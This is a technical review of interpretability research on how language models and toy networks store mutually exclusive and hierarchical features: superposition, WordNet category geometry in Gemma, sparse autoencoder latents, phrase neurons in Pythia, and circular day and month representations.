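*Toy Models of Superposition* tested sets of features without parent concepts, and later toy experiments cover only parts of a tree. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a network with two hidden dimensions, whose inputs combine features from sets of anticorrelated features. The network stored these features as antipodal pairs even though each feature was active on about half of the inputs.

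The experimenters then trained sparse autoencoders, which break each activation vector down into a few directions from a long list. The autoencoders learned combinations of the original features. In the hierarchical code, a combination of one feature from each level is a leaf.

Combinations are hard to rule out because the same activation vectors can fit two different structures. When one feature from each of two pairs is active at full strength, the four possible activation vectors are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). These vectors also form two opposite pairs on perpendicular lines, so they fit four exclusive leaves as well as two levels with two features each. A reader commented on the post that a plane has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes, and that the activation vectors don't show which pair the experimenters chose.

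Huang and Hahn trained the toy autoencoder on larger groups, with 40 features in two groups of 20 and 12 hidden dimensions. Each group was active on three quarters of inputs, when one randomly chosen member took a value between 0 and 1. After training, features from different groups were always perpendicular. Each group took up five dimensions, and the network left 5.9% of the variance unexplained. Some error was unavoidable, since 40 graded features exceed the limit of 2m, which is 24 here.

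This experiment supports the layout that gives separate dimensions to groups that occur together. It did not test reuse across branches, because the groups had no parents and did not exclude each other. No published toy model seems to have been trained on a full tree with parent features and exclusive children at each level.

Exclusivity alone may not lead such a network to learn the shared code. If only one leaf is active at a time and the loss depends only on the leaves, any arrangement with suitable lengths and angles gives the same loss. Training could favor sharing child dimensions if the network also had to output the parent, or if children in different branches had a property in common.

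### WordNet categories in Gemma

Park and colleagues looked for hierarchies in Gemma-2B, a small language model that Google released in 2024. They studied its unembedding vectors, one for each of about 256,000 tokens. To score a possible next token, the model takes the dot product of its final activation vector and that token's unembedding vector. The researchers first whitened the unembedding vectors, shifting and rescaling them to have mean zero and equal variance in every direction.

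In Park and colleagues' theory, adding the direction for "animal" to the activation vector should make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities of mammals and birds. The direction must therefore have the same dot product with every animal word's vector. With a suitable choice of origin, its dot product with every other word's vector is zero. They set the length of the "animal" vector equal to the direction's dot product with the animal words' vectors, and prove that the vector for a child concept is then the parent's vector plus a perpendicular part.

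They also prove that the vectors of n children form a simplex, but only in the sense that the vectors are the corners of a shape with n − 1 dimensions. The corners need not be equally spaced.

They tested the theory on 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, each with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. They estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words, using a method that looks for a direction along which those words have similar values and differ from other words. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for other words, the held-out 30% scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also scored close to 0. Results for the larger LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

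They then calculated how adding the difference between two parent vectors changed the scores of word pairs. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the change in the natural log of the odds.

| Direction added | Effect on parent contrast | Child contrast | Effect on child contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
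| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The average effects on the children are close to zero, as the theory predicts. But for individual pairs of words, a change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the odds by more than three. The changes depend only on the unembedding vectors and not on the text the model has read, so they test the geometry of the vocabulary rather than how the model processes a hierarchy.

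The similarities between categories fit the parent-plus-offset geometry. Siblings such as "mammal" and "bird" had substantial positive similarity but were nearly perpendicular after shuffling. The cosine between a parent's vector and the difference between child and parent was close to zero, as the theory requires.

### Whether arbitrary categories pass the same tests

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that whitening and high dimension produce these results for almost any categories. In its experiments, Park and colleagues' code gave similar plots of perpendicular vectors and simplices for emotions, for five categories of random objects and for random, untrained unembedding vectors.

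The critique explains this with an invented hierarchy. Suppose a model has as many dimensions as tokens, so that whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular. Call tokens a, b and c "bleggs", and let "lant" be a kind of blegg whose only member is a. With the length that Park and colleagues prescribe, the vector for "blegg" is the average (a + b + c)/3. (The critique uses the sum, but one of the predicted relations then fails.) The vector for "lant" minus the vector for "blegg" is perpendicular to the vector for "blegg", even though the categories are meaningless. This is an instance of the earlier result that any perpendicular directions can be written as a parent part plus a simplex.

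Real models have more tokens than dimensions, but random directions in 2,048 dimensions are still nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√2,048, or about 0.02. The simplices are even less informative, because in a space this large a random vector almost never lies inside the shape formed by a few others, so nearly any set of categories forms a polytope.

*The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* objected that "joy" and "sadness" looked perpendicular when they ought to be opposites. In the comments on an earlier version of this critique, one of the researchers behind the original paper replied that the plot did not use an estimated vector for "joy". With both vectors estimated, their cosine was 0.22, about ten times the typical value for random directions. That is reasonable for two siblings under "emotion" in the parent-plus-offset geometry, where opposite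 meanings should appear in the offsets and the whole vectors can still be similar.

The reply conceded that the first version of the paper had too few baselines and pointed to new ones, including one that replaces each parent with a random category. If a child and an unrelated parent have perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between the parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The cosine is near zero only if the child's vector contains the whole parent vector. Random parents gave values far from zero, so high dimension alone cannot explain the result.

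The overlap in words between parent and child could still explain this result. If each category's vector is the average of perpendicular word vectors, and all of the child's words also belong to the parent, the cosine is exactly zero no matter which categories are chosen. Shuffled vectors also passed the test when the researchers used all the words.

They therefore drew 70% of the words separately for each category. For averages of perpendicular word vectors, this should change the cosine to about −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words, and to −0.14 if it has a fifth. The researchers report −0.2 for the shuffled vectors, while the real ones stayed close to zero. This is good evidence that words in a category share a part that doesn't depend on which of them go into the estimate. Together with the positive similarity of siblings, it supports the existence of a parent part.

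The simplices remain weak evidence. One reader repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary and also got simplices, although their corners were closer to the centre than those for animals.

The experiment provides little evidence about capacity, because the 957 categories would fit in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions without superposition. The exact theory also gives every category a linear readout. This would rule out the shared code, because a linear decoder cannot read a single leaf of that code.

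The whitening method works only for the final layer, so it cannot show how inner layers store hierarchies. *Tree SAE* (2026) studied the inner activations of GPT-2 small using a sparse autoencoder that arranges its features in a tree. For each of several parents, the researchers plotted activation vectors along the two directions of greatest variation. Child features mostly pointed towards their own clusters, but at least one pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes such cases to poor separation in the plot or to children that are active together. Because this kind of plot subtracts the average, children would point apart in it even if they were not exclusive.

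### Hierarchies from word statistics

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, offer a simpler explanation for the geometry that Park and colleagues found. Words close together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often than their individual frequencies would predict. This is compatible with exclusivity, because a single token cannot be both "bird" and "fish", but the two words often appear in the same passage.

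Their theory concerns word2vec, an older method that gives each word a vector based on which words appear near it. They assume that normalised co-occurrence depends only on the distance between two words in the tree and falls with distance. For a binary tree, they prove that the main directions of variation separate broad branches before finer ones. "Bird" and "fish" have the same sign along the direction that separates animals from plants, but opposite signs along a finer direction. The two vectors therefore have a shared part and opposite offsets, as in the parent-plus-offset geometry.

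For a small tree of organisms, Nava and Wyart fitted the dot product of two word vectors as 1.967e^(−1.235t), where t is the number of steps between the words. Siblings are two steps apart, so their cosine similarity in this model is e^(−2.47), or about 0.08. This is still positive, but much less than the 0.44 in the example with equal parent and offset lengths.

Nava and Wyart compared the theory with many 15-word binary trees from WordNet. Both word2vec and Gemma-2B matched the predicted directions much better than shuffled words did, and Gemma's results were similar with and without whitening. Vectors built from the co-occurrence model alone also nearly passed the parent test of Park and colleagues. Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies. Their model also does not assume that siblings exclude each other. However, it applies directly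 only to word2vec, and they leave extending it to language model training as an open problem.

A word2vec embedding keeps only as many of these directions as it has dimensions, starting with the most important. In a tree of uniform depth, it therefore tends to lose the finest contrasts between siblings first. *Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* found a similar order while training an image classifier on CIFAR-100. The share of the gradient related to contrasts within the broader classes rose from 0.68 to 0.74, which suggests that the network learned the broader classes first.

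In the theory of Nava and Wyart, the direction that separates birds from fish is perpendicular to the one that separates flowers from trees. Word statistics that depend only on distance in the tree therefore give each branch its own dimensions. Reuse can arise when branches share an attribute. Nava and Wyart cite work by Korchinski and colleagues, who argue that attributes such as gender produce the relation king − man + woman = queen. This relation implies that the vectors for king and woman have the same sum as those for queen and man, just as two pairs of dogs and cars are indistinguishable in the shared code.

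## Exclusive features in trained language models

Several kinds of mutually exclusive features share dimensions in trained language models. To show that exclusivity is the reason, researchers would have to find that features that can occur together overlap less than equally rare features that can't.

### Token identity

Each position in a text holds exactly one token, so token identities form a mutually exclusive group with one member always active. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 50,257 tokens and 768 dimensions, or about 65 tokens per dimension.

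*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) measured how much the vectors that score each possible next token overlap in four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The paper rescaled the vectors to length 1 and averaged the squared dot products between different tokens. This average fell roughly in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width.

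Any set of vectors spread fairly evenly would give that result. For GPT-2 small's vocabulary and width, the lowest possible average is 0.00128, and random directions give 0.00130. That 1.5% difference is too small to tell a careful arrangement from a random one.

The toy model that Liu and colleagues built to explain the measurement also has no mutually exclusive features. Its features are independent, with one active per input on average, so about a quarter of inputs contain two or more. When the network represents all its features, its loss still falls as 1/m over a wide range of feature frequencies. Token vectors clearly share dimensions, but the 1/m pattern is therefore not evidence that exclusivity caused the sharing.

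Exclusivity makes the tokens easy to read back. If tokens had random directions of length 1 in 768 dimensions, the correct token would have a reading of 1, and its strongest competitor would typically have a reading of about 0.15. Even the closest pair in the vocabulary would have a dot product of only about 0.22. Related tokens in real models lie closer together than random directions do, so the gap between their readings is smaller. No study of a model released in 2026 seems to have reported both how its token vectors overlap and how accurately a decoder can recover tokens from its inner layers.

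### Why models use more dimensions than naming requires

Distinguishing the tokens would take far fewer dimensions. The kissing arrangement in 24 dimensions has nearly four times as many vectors as GPT-2 has tokens, and 32 dimensions are enough for Gemma's 256,000 tokens.

But a model must also represent the properties of each token, and these are not exclusive, since one token can be plural, capitalised and French. The token is represented by a vector called its embedding, and a linear readout of a property is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates plus a constant. Apart from the constant, a model can read at most 24 linearly independent properties exactly from 24 coordinates, and at most 768 from 768.

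Gurnee and colleagues found signs that the Pythia models, a family from the research group EleutherAI, spread information about particular prefixes and suffixes over many dimensions. No small set of neurons detected them well, but a classifier that used many neurons was fairly accurate. They suggest that the model doesn't need dedicated neurons here because the token embedding already contains the information.

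Predicting the next token also requires more dimensions. Only one token will come next, but the model must give each candidate a probability, and several may be likely. Suppose six tokens lie at the corners of a hexagon, and the model should divide its prediction evenly between two that are 120 degrees apart. If the final activation vector is the sum of their directions, each scores 1/2, but the token between them scores 1. No other activation vector works, because only neighbouring corners of a polygon can tie for the highest score.

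When token vectors point in random directions in 768 dimensions, the sum of two of them gives each of those tokens a score of about 1, while the highest score among the other tokens is about 0.22. A sum of twelve still scores its own tokens above all others, whose highest score is only about 0.53. The extra width therefore lets the model express almost any short list of candidate tokens.

A layer may also need to keep the identities of earlier tokens. If directions are random and the decoder chooses the strongest sibling, the earlier formula gives about 525 dimensions for ten tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, or two thirds of GPT-2 small's width.

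Wider models predict better. Liu and colleagues fitted the loss of their four model families as a constant plus a term proportional to 1/m^0.91, and they argue that much of the improvement comes from smaller overlaps between tokens. But the wider models also have more parameters and usually more layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that processing in those layers contributes to the loss too.

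### Phrases in the Pythia models

A phrase such as "social security" has a meaning that neither word has alone. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that detect such phrases. A neuron here is one of the numbers a layer produces immediately after applying its nonlinear function.

They started with the thousand most common pairs of alphabetic words in a large collection of text. They removed pairs in which one word made the other easy to guess, then hand-picked 21 whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. For each phrase, they collected 2,000 short passages that ended with it, 4,000 that ended with its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that ended with its second word preceded by a different word.

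They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a feature from a network's activations. Each probe could read only a limited number of neurons, at the last token of the passage. They scored each probe by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects, and equals 1 for a perfect probe. Across all the features in the study, including parts of speech and programming languages, probes scored 0.83 on average with the best single neuron and about 0.90 with the best eight. They scored 0.57 with one random neuron and 0.76 with eight.

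For the phrases, many single neurons separated the passages almost perfectly. But the same neurons also fired for many unrelated word sequences in a much wider range of text. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

Combining neurons removed most of this ambiguity. In Pythia-1B, which has 8,192 neurons per layer, Gurnee and colleagues picked out three neurons from one layer that responded to "social security". Each also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word sequence they observed. They believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. They show similar plots for all 21 phrases.

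They argue that word sequences are especially suited to superposition because they are exclusive and binary. Only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, and it is either "social security" or not. The phrase is also easy to detect because a neuron needs only the current token and the previous one, so there can be a wide gap between its response to the phrase and its response to anything else. By contrast, detecting whether a text is in French may depend on many small clues, so that feature behaves more like a graded value.

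Suppose that a phrase activates three neurons, and that each neuron responds to a random 1% of all phrases. If only one phrase can be present at a time, another phrase activates all three neurons with probability one in a million. If phrases instead occur independently, with one present on average, different phrases can activate different neurons among the three, and false detections are about five times as common as with exclusive phrases. Adding a fourth neuron has a larger effect than exclusivity, reducing false detections by a factor of about 100 for exclusive phrases.

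Phrases are also exclusive only if they have the same length. "Social security number" and "security number," for example, can both be present at the same token. Gurnee and colleagues did not compare their phrases with equally rare features that can occur together, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of exclusivity from that of rarity.

Gurnee and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence, from the weights. In the first quarter of the layers, neurons tend to have large input weights and strongly negative biases, as in the circular arrangement for binary siblings. But a neuron that detects "social" and "security" together also needs a negative bias, because it must not activate when only one word is present. It can compute ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 otherwise, even if it represents no other phrase. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge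 that something other than superposition may explain the weights.

Other features in the same models are nearly exclusive but seem to have neurons of their own. Some neurons in the middle layers respond almost only to French text, and others to Go code. A passage is usually in just one language, so these features could share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that language is important enough to justify a separate neuron. Fixing the French neuron at zero increased the loss on French text by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the largest one. They warn that such a neuron might also respond to rare features that nobody has noticed.

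More recent theory limits how far capacity calculations apply to these neurons. The phrase neurons must compute whether two words occur together, whereas the calculations in earlier sections assume that the features already exist and only need storing. The 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues cites a proof that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them. The survey also ranks a successful probe as relatively weak evidence about a feature, because it shows only that the information is present. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour.

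### One neuron in two contexts

Different contexts can also share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues did not observe such neurons, but they illustrate the idea with a hypothetical model in which each of 100 neurons represents one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. Other parts of the activation vector indicate which kind of text the model is processing.

Let a be the activation of one neuron, 0 or 1, and let p be 1 for Python code and r be 1 for a romance novel. A later layer can read the two features as

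Python feature = ReLU(a + p − 1)

romance feature = ReLU(a + r − 1)

The 100 neurons and two context dimensions together represent 200 features. Every further context that excludes the others adds 100 features and uses one more dimension.

The hierarchical code for dogs and cars worked the same way, but it allowed only one child at a time. Here, any combination of the 100 Python features can be active, because each has its own neuron within that context. Only the contexts have to be exclusive. If a romance novel quotes a Python program, both p and r are 1, so every active neuron is read as both of its features.

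### Days, months and years

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of how language models arrange mutually exclusive values. It groups similar directions that a sparse autoencoder learned from GPT-2 small, then examines the part of the activation vector that each group reconstructs. In one group, the days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order. The months and the years of the twentieth century do the same in other groups. Days and months also form circles in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

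Engels and colleagues ask whether such a circle is a single two-dimensional feature or several simpler ones. They call a feature reducible if it splits into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Their example of the second case is "breed of dog" stored along a simplex. To test for this case, they find the largest share of active points that lie close to a single line in a plane.

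That share is 2/3 for the three breeds at the corners of a triangle, because a line can pass through two corners. It is 2/7, or about 0.29, for seven days at the corners of a regular heptagon. The measured value for days in GPT-2 was 0.475, and the points varied in strength as well as angle. The days are as exclusive as the breeds but packed more tightly, so no line comes close to most of them.

The circles are slices of a cone. The direction of greatest variation usually corresponded to how strongly the day or month was active, and this strength set the radius of the circle. If x is the strength and θ the angle, a point on the cone has coordinates (x cos θ, x sin θ, x). An untied decoder can recover any number of graded siblings in three dimensions using these same coordinates, but the match doesn't show that the model decodes the days this way.

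Engels and colleagues tested whether models use the circles by asking them 49 questions about days, such as what day comes two days after Monday, and 144 about months.

| Model | Correct on days (of 49) | Correct on months (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

In Llama and Mistral, researchers trained a linear probe to map the starting day's activation vector onto a circle, using only the five directions of greatest variation. They then moved the point on the circle to the position of a different day, set everything outside the circle to its average over all the questions, and measured how far the model's preference shifted towards the answer for the new day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation vector with one from a question about the new day.

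Intervening on the plane from the sparse autoencoder also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the average difference between the scores of the original and new answers by −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted directly to that layer. The autoencoder's plane was more reliable in other layers. When the researchers applied both to layer 6, the plane still produced a change of −2.32, while the directly fitted circle had almost no effect.

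Engels and colleagues also placed the activation vector at points inside and outside the circle. The point's angle largely determined which day the model chose. Phrases such as "very late on Monday" produced points shifted towards Tuesday, so positions between the seven days are also meaningful.

Because the days of the week are mutually exclusive, a model can store all seven in a plane, and any order around the circle would work. If rotations and reflections count as the same arrangement, there are 360 ways to arrange seven days and nearly 20 million ways to arrange twelve months. Calendar order is useful because moving forward two days is then a rotation of about 103 degrees from any starting day. But GPT-2 has these circles and can hardly do the arithmetic, so the circles can form for other reasons. For instance, Prieto and colleagues obtained a circle of months from autoencoders trained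 only on which words occur together.

For longer ordered sets, order and exclusivity favour different arrangements. If a running count from 1 to 100, such as the number of characters so far in a line, is placed on a circle, neighbouring counts have a relative margin of only 0.002. The margin grows to 0.074 if the layer adds a second circle on which the count goes round twice, a third on which it goes round three times, and so on up to ten, all scaled so that the whole vector has length 1. The counts then lie on a single closed curve in these 20 dimensions, where neighbouring counts have a dot product of 0.93 and counts two apart have 0.72.

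If the counts only had to be distinguished, eight dimensions could hold all 100 at least 60 degrees apart, with a relative margin of at least 0.5. Placing similar counts close together removes much of that margin. Large positive overlaps between neighbours are therefore a sign that the counts are ordered, since exclusivity alone would let them spread out.

### Do latents that never fire together overlap more?

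Researchers chose the day and phrase features in advance. Sparse autoencoders let researchers test thousands of features at once. A latent is a direction that an autoencoder learns, together with its activation.

Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, come closest to testing whether latents that do not fire together overlap more. They combine overlap with use in a single measure. For latents i and j, with directions dᵢ and dⱼ of length 1 and activations zᵢ and zⱼ, it is

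Iᵢⱼ = (dᵢ·dⱼ) E[zᵢzⱼ]

where E is the average over all inputs. If two latents never fire together, Iᵢⱼ is zero however much their directions overlap.

Their theory gives a reason why latents that fire together should become perpendicular. If the autoencoder reads each latent along its own direction, with no bias, any overlap between two active latents distorts both readings, as in the toy autoencoder with two exclusive pairs. The reconstruction error doesn't change this, because it is perpendicular to both directions when the latents' activations minimize it. Inputs that activate only one of the two latents don't require them to be perpendicular.

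They tested this on Pythia-160M with four types of sparse autoencoder, each with 16,384 latents, of which about 40 were active at a time. In autoencoders with the restrictions the theory assumes, the average squared overlap between directions rose during training, while the squared values of Iᵢⱼ fell from their peak. The pairs that fired together most often and most strongly had overlaps near zero or slightly negative, so the added overlap seems to be mostly between latents that rarely fire together.

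The pattern changed when the autoencoder had a bias, could vary its encoder's strength, or had separate directions for reading and reconstruction. In these cases, many latents that often fired together had positively overlapping reconstruction directions. With separate reading directions, the encoder could still respond to each latent with little interference from the others. So the overlap in a dictionary between latents that fire together depends partly on the autoencoder's design.

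A stricter test would compare pairs of latents that never fire together with pairs that sometimes do. But many pairs fail to fire together in a limited sample by chance. With 40 of 16,384 latents active on each token, an average independent pair would fire together about six times in a million tokens. Even if all latents were equally common, about 400,000 of the 134 million pairs would never fire together in that sample. Rare latents make the problem worse, so a fair comparison has to match pairs by how often each latent fires.

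### How a sparse autoencoder can create exclusivity

A sparse autoencoder can also produce latents that look exclusive when the underlying feature is continuous. Suppose the activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle. Four latents, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes, can reconstruct them exactly, but most inputs need two active latents. Twelve latents placed at equal intervals around the circle can reconstruct 97.7% of the variance with only one active at a time, even though the data contain no exclusive categories. Neighbouring latents in this set have directions with a dot product of 0.87.

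The sparsity penalty discourages an autoencoder from representing a circle with two axes, so it tends to learn many directions around the circle. Engels and colleagues rely on this effect when they look for circles by grouping similar directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes latents that likewise act as local detectors on other curved sets of values. It also warns that how often latents fire together reflects both the shape of such a set and which concepts happen to appear together in text.

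This arrangement doesn't seem to account for most latents in language models. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) compared each latent's direction with that of its nearest neighbour. The similarities were much higher than for random directions, but few were extreme. Some autoencoders had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97, and those that were still active were unusual in other ways.

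Competition between similar latents can also make them appear mutually exclusive. If two directions overlap strongly, activating one already explains most of what the other would add, so the sparsity constraint favours using only one. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that in autoencoders that keep a fixed number of the largest activations, a latent may have the right direction and still hardly ever be active, because other latents usually have larger activations. High overlap would then be the cause of two latents not firing together, rather than a result of exclusivity in the text.

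Comparing latents from separate autoencoders avoids this competition. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared latents from two dictionaries trained on GPT-2, with 768 and 1,536 latents. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the latents were active. Strongly overlapping latents from separate autoencoders thus tend to respond to the same inputs.

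Similarity in meaning further complicates the comparison, since exclusive siblings are usually related and may overlap positively because of what they share. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), latents with more similar directions tended to have more similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of 0.42. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found in toy models that overlap between latents was lowest when the number of active latents matched the true number of active features. When the numbers did not match, latents mixed correlated and anticorrelated features.

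Even two latents with nearly opposite directions could represent either two exclusive features or the two ends of a single scale. Most sparse autoencoders allow only positive activations, so they need two latents to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses a score to identify pairs of latents whose reading and reconstruction directions are both nearly opposite.

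*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an autoencoder whose latents can be positive or negative, so a single latent can store opposed content. At one site in Pythia-1B, 5 of 64 latents were used in both directions, and at several other sites at most one was. In one example, positive values marked a sentence about a campaign group in education, while negative values marked text about Murdoch-owned media and product advertising. These topics are not really siblings in a natural hierarchy. The low counts are also weak evidence about large exclusive groups, whose directions should be nearly perpendicular on average rather than opposed.

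A better test would take its features from the text instead of from a sparse autoencoder. Researchers could compare exclusive pairs with pairs that sometimes occur together, matched for frequency and similarity of meaning, and measure the squared overlap of each pair's directions in the model itself. If models use exclusivity to save space, the exclusive pairs should overlap more. No published study seems to have made this comparison, or trained otherwise identical language models on text in which the same features are exclusive for one model and independent for the other.

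## What happens when siblings do occur together

Whether two siblings exclude each other depends on how much of the input one activation vector has to describe. A token has one identity and a dog usually has one breed, but a paragraph about a dog show can name a dozen breeds. Even when there is only one dog, a layer may have to represent several breeds, because the model can assign some probability to each.

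### How exclusivity fades as the window grows

Suppose a text consists of short records, each naming at most one breed, and that beagles and poodles each appear in 1% of records. Within a record, the two features are mutually exclusive. Now let one vector describe 20 independent records. The window contains a beagle with probability 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18.2%, and both breeds with probability

1 − 2(0.99)²⁰ + 0.98²⁰ ≈ 3.2%

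Independent features that were each present in 18.2% of windows would occur together in 3.3% of them, so a window of 20 records removes nearly all of the exclusivity. In real text, neighbouring records also tend to share a topic, so a window that mentions one breed is more likely than usual to mention another, and the correlation can become positive.

A language model has a separate vector for each token, but each vector can also contain information about earlier tokens. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) created eight mutually exclusive states by pushing the activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B along one of eight unrelated directions at each token while it wrote ordinary-looking text. From one token to the next, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring.

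Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on this text and averaged its activation vectors over all tokens with the same state. The eight averages formed a ring in the right order, but this may be because the vector still contains a trace of the previous state just after a switch. The previous state is always a neighbour, so the trace would pull neighbouring averages together. When Jerpelea used only tokens before the first switch in each document, the ring disappeared from the two directions of greatest variation. A weaker ring remained in another plane, where it explained 38% of the variation between the averages and fitted the true order better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. So an activation vector may contain traces of two states even though only one state holds at each token.

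### How much co-occurrence an arrangement tolerates

Representing two features as an antipodal pair gives a lower expected squared error than dropping the rarer one if fewer than half of the inputs with the rarer feature also contain the other. Let B be the rarer feature (or either one, if they are equally common), present on a fraction p_B of inputs, and let both be present on a fraction r. Sharing a dimension has an expected squared error of 2r and dropping B has an error of p_B, so sharing is better when r/p_B is below 1/2.

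For example, suppose poodles appear in 10% of pictures, borzois in 1%, and both in 0.6%. Then 6% of poodle pictures contain a borzoi, but 60% of borzoi pictures contain a poodle. Representing the two breeds as an antipodal pair gives an error of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for leaving out borzois.

This threshold is generous, but the errors below it can be severe. If the beagle has strength 1 and the poodle 0.4, the decoder outputs 0.6 for the beagle and 0 for the poodle. If they have equal strength, it outputs 0 for both. Other arrangements produce different errors when two siblings are active at full strength.

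| Arrangement | Siblings per dimension | Reading when two siblings are active |
|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | both 0 |
| Triangle | 1.5 | both 1/2 |
| Simplex of ten | 1.1 | both 8/9 |
| Hexagon, siblings 120 degrees apart | 3 | both 0, and the sibling between them 1 |

When two siblings in a simplex of n are active together, each has a readout of 1 − 1/(n−1) instead of 1. An occasional second sibling therefore causes little error in a large simplex, but a simplex saves only one dimension. A hexagon saves more dimensions, but its errors are worse because a beagle and a poodle together can look like a single husky.

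### Months that occur together

Prieto and colleagues studied groups like this in real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words. For each run of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they made a list of 10,000 ones and zeros marking which words appeared. This gave about 1.6 million training examples. They trained the tied ReLU autoencoder to compress each list into a few hundred to 1,000 numbers and then reconstruct it.

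The months of the year are siblings by meaning, but they are far from mutually exclusive in windows of this size. January occurs with February and December more often than with August. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions of the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when plotted along the two directions of greatest variation, and the word lists themselves gave the same circle.

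The months that occur together most often lie next to each other on the circle, whereas exclusive siblings should point away from each other. Positive overlap between neighbouring months can help the decoder. To see why, consider a linear autoencoder, and measure each feature from its average. If the data vary in no more dimensions than the layer has, the interference in the reading of feature i is

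(1 − |wᵢ|²) fᵢ

Features that occur together add exactly the amount missing from each feature's own signal, |wᵢ|² fᵢ. A word whose direction has squared length 0.3 gets 30% of its reading from its own signal and the other 70% from words that occur with it. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, although no two of their directions were perpendicular. The circle shows only part of their arrangement, because the months also rise and fall along the third axis of a three-dimensional plot. The decoder can use every dimension of the layer.

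In the same kind of network, the reading for "Beatles" depends on the other words in the input. "Beatles" is too rare to have a nearly separate direction, and its reading is close to zero when it is the only word in the input. On real text, however, its R² is above 0.5, and other words improve its reading in 81% of the validation samples that contain it. When "Beatles" is absent, the ReLU and a negative bias prevent related words from producing a false detection.

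Related words form clear clusters in a network with 200 dimensions and weaker clusters in one with 800. The clusters are clear again at 800 dimensions if training includes weight decay, which penalizes long directions. Filtering out interference word by word requires directions of length about 1, so the squared lengths of all the directions add up to about 10,000. If the network instead projects the words onto m shared directions, the squared lengths add up to only m.

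Frequency also matters, since the months become perpendicular at smaller layer widths than the rarer Roman numerals do. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder to reach that threshold. Even words with an R² below 0.3 formed meaningful clusters, so a word's position near related words doesn't show that a decoder can recover it.

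Two further experiments connect these results to the amount of text each sample covers. When Prieto and colleagues built each sample from more text, more words were active at once, fewer directions captured 95% of the variation, and a linear decoder could reproduce more of the network's output. They then trained a small transformer to predict, at each position, which words had appeared so far. Each position holds only one word, but the target includes all the earlier ones. The months again formed a circle.

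### From a circle to antipodal pairs

Prieto and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on twelve artificial months. For each input, they picked a point on a circle near one of the months. Each month was active with a probability that fell with its distance from the point. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder arranged the months in a circle, as a linear autoencoder does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs, and with twelve it gave each month its own dimension.

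The co-occurrence rates explain the change at six dimensions. Opposite months are nearly exclusive, even though the group as a whole is not. With the default settings the paper lists for this kind of data, and ignoring a small random shift in the chosen point, each month is active on 36% of inputs. When a given month is active, each neighbouring month is also active 71% of the time, but the opposite month only 1.5% of the time.

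If the network gives each pair of opposite months its own axis, perpendicular to the others, it needs six dimensions to hold all twelve months. The expected squared error is then about 0.06, or 2% of the total variance. A linear autoencoder with six dimensions leaves an error of at least 0.46, because each month turns on partly at random and every direction the autoencoder drops contains some of that randomness.

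Siblings don't always point apart, so knowing that features are siblings isn't enough to predict their geometry. If the network has enough dimensions, it gives opposite directions to months that rarely occur together, but otherwise it groups months that often occur together.

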